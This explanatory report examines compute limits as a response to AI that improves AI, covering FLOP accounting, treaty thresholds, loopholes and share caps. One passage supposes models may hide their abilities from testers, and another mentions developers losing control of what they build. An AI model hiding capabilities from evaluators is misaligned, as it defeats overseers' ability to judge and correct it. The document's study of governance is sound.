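# Limits on Computing Power as a Response to Self-Improving AI

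## Computing power and AI that improves AI

Compute limits are rules that would restrict how much computing power a company or state may use or hold for artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed them because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building better ones, which requires very large numbers of specialised chips. The proposals rest on the claims that computing power strongly influences how fast AI can improve AI, and that governments can count and control chips far more easily than anything else an AI developer needs.

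### Chips, training and inference

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer combines these weights, through multiplication and addition, with numbers that represent the text or images it has received. AI chips do thousands of these operations at a time. Most of these chips descend from graphics processors, which were designed to draw images and which AI researchers began using around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). People in the field call the computing power that AI uses "compute".

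A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format these chips use. Total computation is counted in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training. Twenty thousand H100s working at 40% of that peak would take a little under five months to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, they would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Newer chips are faster and rival designs differ, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total performance.

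Developers use chips for training and inference. In training, they run huge amounts of data through the network and adjust the weights until its outputs improve. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for months and produces one set of weights. Inference is the use of the trained model. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a company can run many copies at once, and by 2024 most AI compute went to inference. Much of the same hardware can do either job, which matters for any rule that restricts only one of them.

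Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Companies kept buying them because a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size rise, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

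### The self-improvement loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines". He called the result an intelligence explosion. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good's argument depends on repetition, with each system building the next. This process, in which AI systems design and train increasingly capable successors, is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

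AI can improve AI by doing the ordinary work of an AI company. Staff decide what to try, write the code, run experiments on small models, read the results and use the ideas that worked in training the next large model. An AI model can take over any of these tasks in part or entirely. When the new model is ready, the company gives it the same tasks. If it does them better than its predecessor, the model after that arrives sooner or is more capable.

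*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways a better model can advance AI research. A more capable model can do more kinds of research task. A more efficient model does the same tasks with less compute, so the same chips can run more copies of it, which Tadepalli likens to population growth among automated researchers. Progress from efficiency alone eventually stalls, because the tasks that no model can do hold up the rest.

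Each stage of the self-improvement loop requires chips. Researchers can rarely tell whether a change to a training method helps without training a model, so experiments take compute. Training the successor model takes the largest single block of compute. The automated researchers also use compute, since each is a running copy of a model.

That last use could be enormous. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers one developer could run on its current chips in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They put OpenAI's output at about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of words, a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output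 would equal about 20 million researcher-days, though they say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that models as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than present ones.

Twenty million researchers would still have to share the chips for their experiments, and Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on how much this would slow their work. They also note that good ideas get harder to find, some tasks may be hard to automate, training data may run short, and training runs can take a long time. They still focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, while better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction.

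### What AI already does in AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how much AI contributes to AI development at the company, which makes the Claude models. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it.

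Claude is also good at experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise of making a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

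A more open-ended trial tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

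People still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic tried to measure progress on this kind of judgement by collecting 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking models what they would do next. Another Claude model, used as a judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This sample makes the models look better than they are, because it contains only human choices with room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

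AI has continued to take on more of the work of AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output.

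Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called their disclosures patchy and voluntary, and warned that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Some outside evidence is now available. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before.

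The sceptics' main objection is that the gains come mostly on well-specified tasks. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that they cluster where a computer can check the answer. He points to an experiment in which models worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions and human researchers graded the results. The models could build the experiments, but they kept using approaches that had plainly failed.

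Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, so automating everything except the choice of direction would still speed up research by letting each researcher steer far more work. Full recursive self-improvement would be a further step, which Anthropic says it has not reached and does not regard as inevitable. If it happened, the company expects the availability of compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms to determine the pace of AI development.

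### From a small lead to a decisive one

If compute sets the pace of AI progress, whoever has more of it may pull ahead of everyone else. At the extreme, they would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces this reasoning through the writings of people who expect such an outcome, and calls it the dominance doctrine.

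Suppose two developers have equally good software, but one has somewhat more compute. That developer can run more automated researchers and more experiments, so its software improves faster and gets more out of each chip. Its lead in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) therefore becomes larger than its lead in chips. The additional effective compute then speeds up its research further.

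The gap then widens if each doubling in the quality of the developers' software comes faster than the last. If the doublings come at a fixed interval, a developer that is one doubling ahead stays one doubling ahead. In the illustrative model that Chan and colleagues use for fully automated research, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Suppose a second developer follows the same curve with the same compute, but starts 4.5 months later. The leader is ahead by a factor of two when the follower starts. Seventeen months after its own start, the leader has completed nine doublings and the follower about four, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of around 30.

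Proponents of this argument expect very advanced AI to produce military capabilities that would let the leader disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Examples include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence.

Several conditions must hold for all this to work. AI must do nearly all the research, or the tasks left to people will limit how fast it goes. Each improvement must speed up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. Rivals must fail to copy, steal or rediscover the leader's methods while the lead is still small. The leader must quickly turn AI capability into military power, although factories and physical tests take time. Rivals must also not strike first, though Chan and colleagues think the prospect of such a lead could tempt them to attack.

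The leader must also keep control of its own systems. Proponents of what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine accept the forecast of runaway progress but expect the winner of the race to lose control of what it has built, along with everyone else. Proponents of the replacement doctrine, their third group, expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone the means to overpower all others. Some measurements now support the link from automated research to faster progress, but almost none support the link from faster progress to military dominance, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

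### Why proposals target compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues compare the four and find compute by far the easiest to govern. Large AI data centres are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and draw as much electricity as a town. Chips are countable, and their speed is measurable. They are also physical goods, so whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and while one user is using it, nobody else can.

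Data and algorithms are harder to control than computing power once they are public, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Model weights are files too, so anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. Governments could in principle restrict what skilled people may work on, but talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit such restrictions.

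The supply chain makes control even easier. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95%. Google, its main competitor in chip design, rents out its chips through the cloud instead of selling them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both companies' chips and an estimated 90% of all leading-edge logic chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new supplier cannot appear quickly. Since October 2022, the United States has used these choke points to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

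Compute is easy to govern, but it is not always the right thing to govern. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 surpassed human performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, and they call suspicion for that reason healthy.

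### What a limit can count

A training-run cap bans training any model with more than a set number of FLOP. It applies to each training run separately, so a company could comply and still devote its data centres to running automated researchers. A reporting threshold is also set in FLOP, but developers may exceed it if they disclose what they are doing.

Other proposals count chips, usually in H100-equivalents. A share cap limits the fraction of all AI compute that one company or state may hold, and a lead cap limits the ratio of its compute to a rival's. Both caps address the race between developers, but a developer could comply with either and still devote all its chips to self-improvement.

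A research-compute cap lets a company own as many chips as it likes but limits the fraction it may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) model a cap of 15% in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

The choice matters because when chips are barred from one use, developers soon put them to another. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other models onto the hardware, which according to OpenAI offset about 85% of the drop.

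## Capping the computation in one training run

A training-run cap is the easiest compute limit to write down because it takes a single number. Developers choose the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so they can check in advance whether a planned run would exceed the cap. The hard parts are picking the number and deciding which computations belong to the run.

### Estimating training compute

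For every token of training text, each weight in the model (also called a parameter) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about 4 more FLOP per weight. The standard estimate is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models activate only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count in this calculation. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 32 billion at a time takes about as much computation per token to train as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

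The chip time a training run needs is its total FLOP divided by the speed the chips actually reach. An H100 working at 40% of its peak does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or nearly 700,000 chip-hours. A thousand H100s finish it in about 29 days. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a similar chip, so the run would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million. They also assume that developers reach only 15% to 35% of peak speed in this kind of training. At those speeds, the thousand chips would need between 33 and 78 days to do the same 10²⁴ FLOP.

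Ten times as much computation takes ten times as many chips or ten times as long. Running at 40% of peak speed, a million H100s would take about 42 minutes to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and 29 days to perform 10²⁷. Cursor, a coding company whose product is now called Grok Build, says the Colossus 2 data centre, which it is using to train its next model, has the equivalent of a million H100s.

Outsiders often cannot do this arithmetic, because many developers publish neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has had to infer the training compute of some models from their benchmark scores. A regulator could not base a ban on such estimates, so a cap depends on disclosure or on monitoring the chips.

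### Where the proposals draw the line

Proposed bans on large training runs set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. So does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people until someone knows how to build it safely. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes 10²⁷ FLOP in his essay *Keep the Future Human*.

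Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that only four specified a threshold. The four were the MIRI agreement, Aguirre's essay, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", and *A Narrow Path* (2025), whose lead author is Miotti. The ban in *A Narrow Path* starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than in Miotti's 2023 draft.

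| Proposal | Bans training above | Regulates training above | Bans processing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | no limit |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | no limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no limit |

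Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the lower limit of 10²⁴ and half the higher limit of 10²⁷. Epoch also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The higher limit would therefore leave every known model legal but stop developers after one or two more increases in scale. The lower limit would ban training runs of a size that dozens of developers have already completed.

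That raises the problem of models that already exist. Miotti's draft prohibits developing, possessing or using any system above the limit, for civilian or military purposes. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti argues that the cap would not impede the vast majority of AI innovation. But by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not find and delete every copy. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models and would restrict only further training of them, to 10²³ FLOP.

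The drafts set different rules for training runs below their limits. For runs between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, Miotti would require developers to follow rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. The parties would review the limit at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to lower it as algorithms improve. An international agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

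In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that not building powerful general AI is in one sense easy, because the only known way to build it requires massive computation. The essay's *Appendixes* sketch how to limit that computation. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year it would require them to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would then negotiate an agreement with China and other chipmaking countries. A new agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if safety guarantees became good enough.

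Aguirre would also limit how fast a finished system may run. His ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, a tenth of Colossus 2. He calculates a system's rate by dividing all the computation that could have changed a new output by the time taken to produce it. A thousand copies of a model that never communicate each have their own rate. If the copies read one another's results, as a team of automated researchers would, their rates add up because their computations all feed into the next output. The speed limit could therefore restrict an automated research workforce even if no one trained a new model.

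### The case for a limit below existing models

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the MIRI team chose such a low threshold. They would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into training it. But nobody can tell what a model can do until after training, and they fear a dangerous model might by then be impossible to contain.

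No one knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Scaling laws predict a model's error, which does not translate directly into abilities such as designing a weapon or running a research project. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both have been improving quickly. MIRI's team adds that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

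They also expect an agreement to take a year or two to come into force. By then, better algorithms and data will let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model than it does today, so they leave a margin. They describe the cap as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

The low limit is harder to enforce because, as MIRI concedes, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ on a thousand. MIRI's team gave this little weight, but they set the lower threshold of 10²² high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the agreement would leave unmonitored, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP at full speed and about 18 days at 40% of it. MIRI calculates that the same chips would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ at full speed. At 40% they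 would take about five years.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of a treaty that set limits below what its parties already had. Under it, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The analogy is imperfect because the AI agreement would leave existing models in use.

The agreement lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Officials may then examine the partly trained model and order a pause. They may also make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate article restricts research into better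 algorithms.

These rules would block the training of a much larger successor and slow the medium-sized experiments that lead up to one, but existing models could still do AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, using more invasive measures. They wrote that in November 2025, and AI now does more of the research at companies such as Anthropic than it did then. A limit on training alone would therefore protect less now than it would have when they proposed it, which makes the restrictions on research more important.

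### Bans and reporting thresholds

The thresholds that lawmakers have adopted impose duties on developers but do not prohibit training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the European threshold and none was known to exceed the American one, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

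Heim and Koessler gave the standard defence of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute correlates with a model's error, error with its abilities, and abilities with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. They concluded that regulators should first use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then test those models to decide on safety measures. They also argued that a crude measure should trigger only light requirements and that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds.

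MIRI's agreement does the opposite, attaching the strictest possible requirement to a threshold ten times lower than Europe's. Heim and Koessler assume that regulators can usually wait for a finished model and test it. MIRI's team think that regulators can't do this for the most dangerous models, yet they too rely on testing between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where officials would examine models during training and pause runs that look worrying. If such tests are reliable at 10²³ FLOP, MIRI's team need a further argument to show that they fail at 10²⁵. The best one is that a model may hide its abilities from testers, or the testers may not know what to look for, and that both problems probably get worse as models become more capable.

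Choosing between a reporting threshold and a ban also affects how much harm a mistake does. A reporting threshold set too low makes some companies fill in unnecessary forms, but a ban set too low stops harmless models from being built, so nobody can use them or test them to discover the error.

### What counts towards a run

Even the unit of computation needs a definition, because chips can multiply numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits and work faster on shorter ones. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, and the draft gives no rule for converting between them. Scher and colleagues count either the total operations in the format used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a developer's count.

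Training usually begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Everything after that is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on smaller, selected sets of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program or another model grades the attempts.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much, and the highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at different companies, so re-measuring each version seemed impractical.

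That advice is now out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers scaled up pre-training about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then made little further progress that way and moved to large amounts of reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same pre-trained base, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Under a cap that counted only pre-training, measured compute would not have increased over that period. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model for which the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an existing base, until post-training had used more compute than pre-training the base. Ordinary fine-tuning still typically uses less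 than 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But a definition that exempts all post-training because some of it is small would exempt most of the computation used to train some current models.

Reinforcement learning also makes computation harder to count. A model uses roughly 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token of an attempt, and training on that token takes another 6. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten and discards the rest, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, and training takes 6. A rule that counted only the training step would miss more than three-quarters of the total. Chips also run less efficiently during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume between 5% and 20% of peak speed, and at 10% a thousand H100s would need almost four months to complete 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who estimated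 FLOP from chip-hours would therefore have to know which kind of training was under way.

**Fine-tuning and runs in stages.** A developer could train a model to just below the limit, save the weights and resume training a month later. If the law treats these as two runs, both are legal. The EU avoids this by counting cumulative compute. Keep the Future Human likewise adds the compute used for fine-tuning, and for preparing the fine-tuning data, to the total used for the original model.

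The drawback of adding everything up is that a small company that slightly adapts a large model is treated as having used all the computation that went into it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant gain of about 2% in general performance from roughly that point. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used an absolute threshold instead. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

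Scher and colleagues set one limit for a training run and a lower one for a post-training run, but they do not specify in their articles on definitions and training whether successive runs on the same model count together. Other provisions make this omission harder to exploit. Inspectors must approve every run above 10²² FLOP, so they could refuse to let a series continue. Someone who kept each run below 10²² FLOP, using sixteen unmonitored H100s, would need about five years and a hundred runs to accumulate 10²⁴ FLOP.

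Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" and gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. If a cap applies only to the computation used in the student's own training, a developer can stay under it by distilling a model that was trained with more computation than the cap allows.

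A recital to the EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the cumulative total. Keep the Future Human goes further and adds the teacher model's entire training compute to the student's. A student trained with 10²³ FLOP from a teacher trained with 10²⁶ would count as slightly more than 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a rougher correction: regulators would assume that reusing a model saved up to ten times the compute. Under that rule, a student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could count as 2 × 10²⁵ and cross the European threshold.

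Counting the compute that went into the teacher model is more accurate but much harder to do. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Such a developer does not know how much compute went into Claude and has good reason not to disclose the extraction. Web text also contains model output, usually unlabeled. Aguirre stops tracing at any point where a person has significantly changed the material. This is sensible in principle, but inspectors would have to judge how much editing is significant.

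**Merged and expanded models.** A developer can merge several models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. It can also take a small trained model, add parameters and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, and they recommend that regulators add the saving back to the model's compute total. Aguirre's accounting would cover both methods, because it includes every computation that shaped the final weights. If several merged models share a base, it would count that base only once. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises weights through search or learning, so a plain average might not qualify.

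**Experiments and failed runs.** Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

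Aguirre does not count trial models that people reject. Scher and colleagues count large searches over training settings as part of a run if the searches update a model's weights. Their definition makes it harder to disguise one very large run as many small ones, but separate experiments would still escape the limit. A cap on each run also doesn't restrict the number of runs. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that the largest site at the end of 2025 could complete more than twenty GPT-4-scale runs a month. Under a cap at that scale, its owner could legally keep every chip busy with training.

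### More computation after training

Developers can also get better answers by having a finished model do more work on each question, such as reasoning longer or producing many attempts and selecting the best. Neither method adds to training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the European and American thresholds impose no obligations on inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute usually lets a developer train a model with about 100 times less compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one trained with 10²⁶. For mathematics and programming, they find that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

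This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that with many techniques, extra inference eventually stops helping, and that getting past this plateau takes substantial research. A model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more compute. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it could not have done before with any amount of inference. It also warns that there is little data on the returns to reinforcement learning, and that the price of reaching a given level of ability by inference falls quickly.

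*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. Inference is difficult to include in a single FLOP total. A developer can estimate the training total in advance, and it stops growing when training ends, but the inference total rises with every user, so even a harmless chatbot with enough customers would eventually pass any limit. A regulator could instead limit the computation used for each answer, or limit the rate as Aguirre does, but would then have to monitor the chips for as long as the model was in use.

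Replacing training with inference makes most sense for a developer who needs relatively few, very good answers. A company using its model for its own research could accept a much higher cost per answer, while one serving a billion people would pay the extra cost on every reply and would rather train a better model. Chan and colleagues calculated a figure of 20 million researcher-days for OpenAI's daily output. If every automated researcher needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, that figure would fall to between 20,000 and 200,000. Even the lower number is more than the research staff of any AI company, and a training-run cap would not restrict any of that work.

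## Capping one holder's share of computing power or lead over rivals

Share caps and lead caps limit how many chips a company or state may hold, regardless of what it trains on them. They are harder to define than a training-run cap because each holder's limit depends on what the others have.

### Who holds AI compute

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI calculates that these five American companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

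All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share has been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggling at more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, but it would take millions to close much of the gap.

The companies that own the most chips are often not the ones that build the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Google and Meta have their own AI laboratories, but they also use their chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show users, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference.

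Frontier labs' shares of computing power depend on whether the total includes all chips or only those in use. Because chips take time to install, the main scenario in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Share of chips sold | Share of chips running | Share among these five |
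|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 8.7% | 10.9% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 7.9% | 9.9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 10% |

Together the five used well under half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems, image generators and models for biology.

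Leading developers' share of the world's compute may grow quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together use 20% of the total and quadruple their use every year while the total triples. Their combined share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. If each started with 10%, each would pass a quarter of the total in a little over three years. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast names economies of scale in training and scarce compute among the forces pushing the industry towards centralisation, and leaves open whether anything can counter them.

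### Extra oversight above a share

In a September 2026 interview with the news site The Information, Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, proposed that governments regulate the largest holders of AI compute like systemically important banks. Bridgewater's profile page, *Greg Jensen*, summarises the interview in one sentence. According to a more detailed Chinese news report, Yang's *Computing Power Has Become an Indispensable Basic Resource* (2026), Jensen suggested extra regulation for any company with more than a certain share of American or global compute, and gave 5% as an example.

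This approach is modeled on the system the United States built after the 2008 financial crisis. Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* describes how an inter-agency group, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, met a couple of times a year to decide which banks and other firms were systemically important. A similar body for AI would count each company's chips, name the companies above the threshold and impose extra duties on them. Bridgewater also wants regulators to interview laboratory staff regularly about the risks of models in development, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026). By October the firm had informally discussed its AI proposals with policymakers from both parties.

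Bank supervisors worry mostly about a large bank failing, whereas much of the worry about AI is that a large developer will succeed, and supervision alone would let that developer's share of compute keep growing. Jensen's other suggestion goes further than supervision. He said a ceiling on how much compute one company may hold would be acceptable, and compared it to the position limits in some financial markets, which restrict how many contracts one trader may hold. But a trader can sell contracts in minutes, while a company that exceeds a compute limit has to find someone to take over a data centre.

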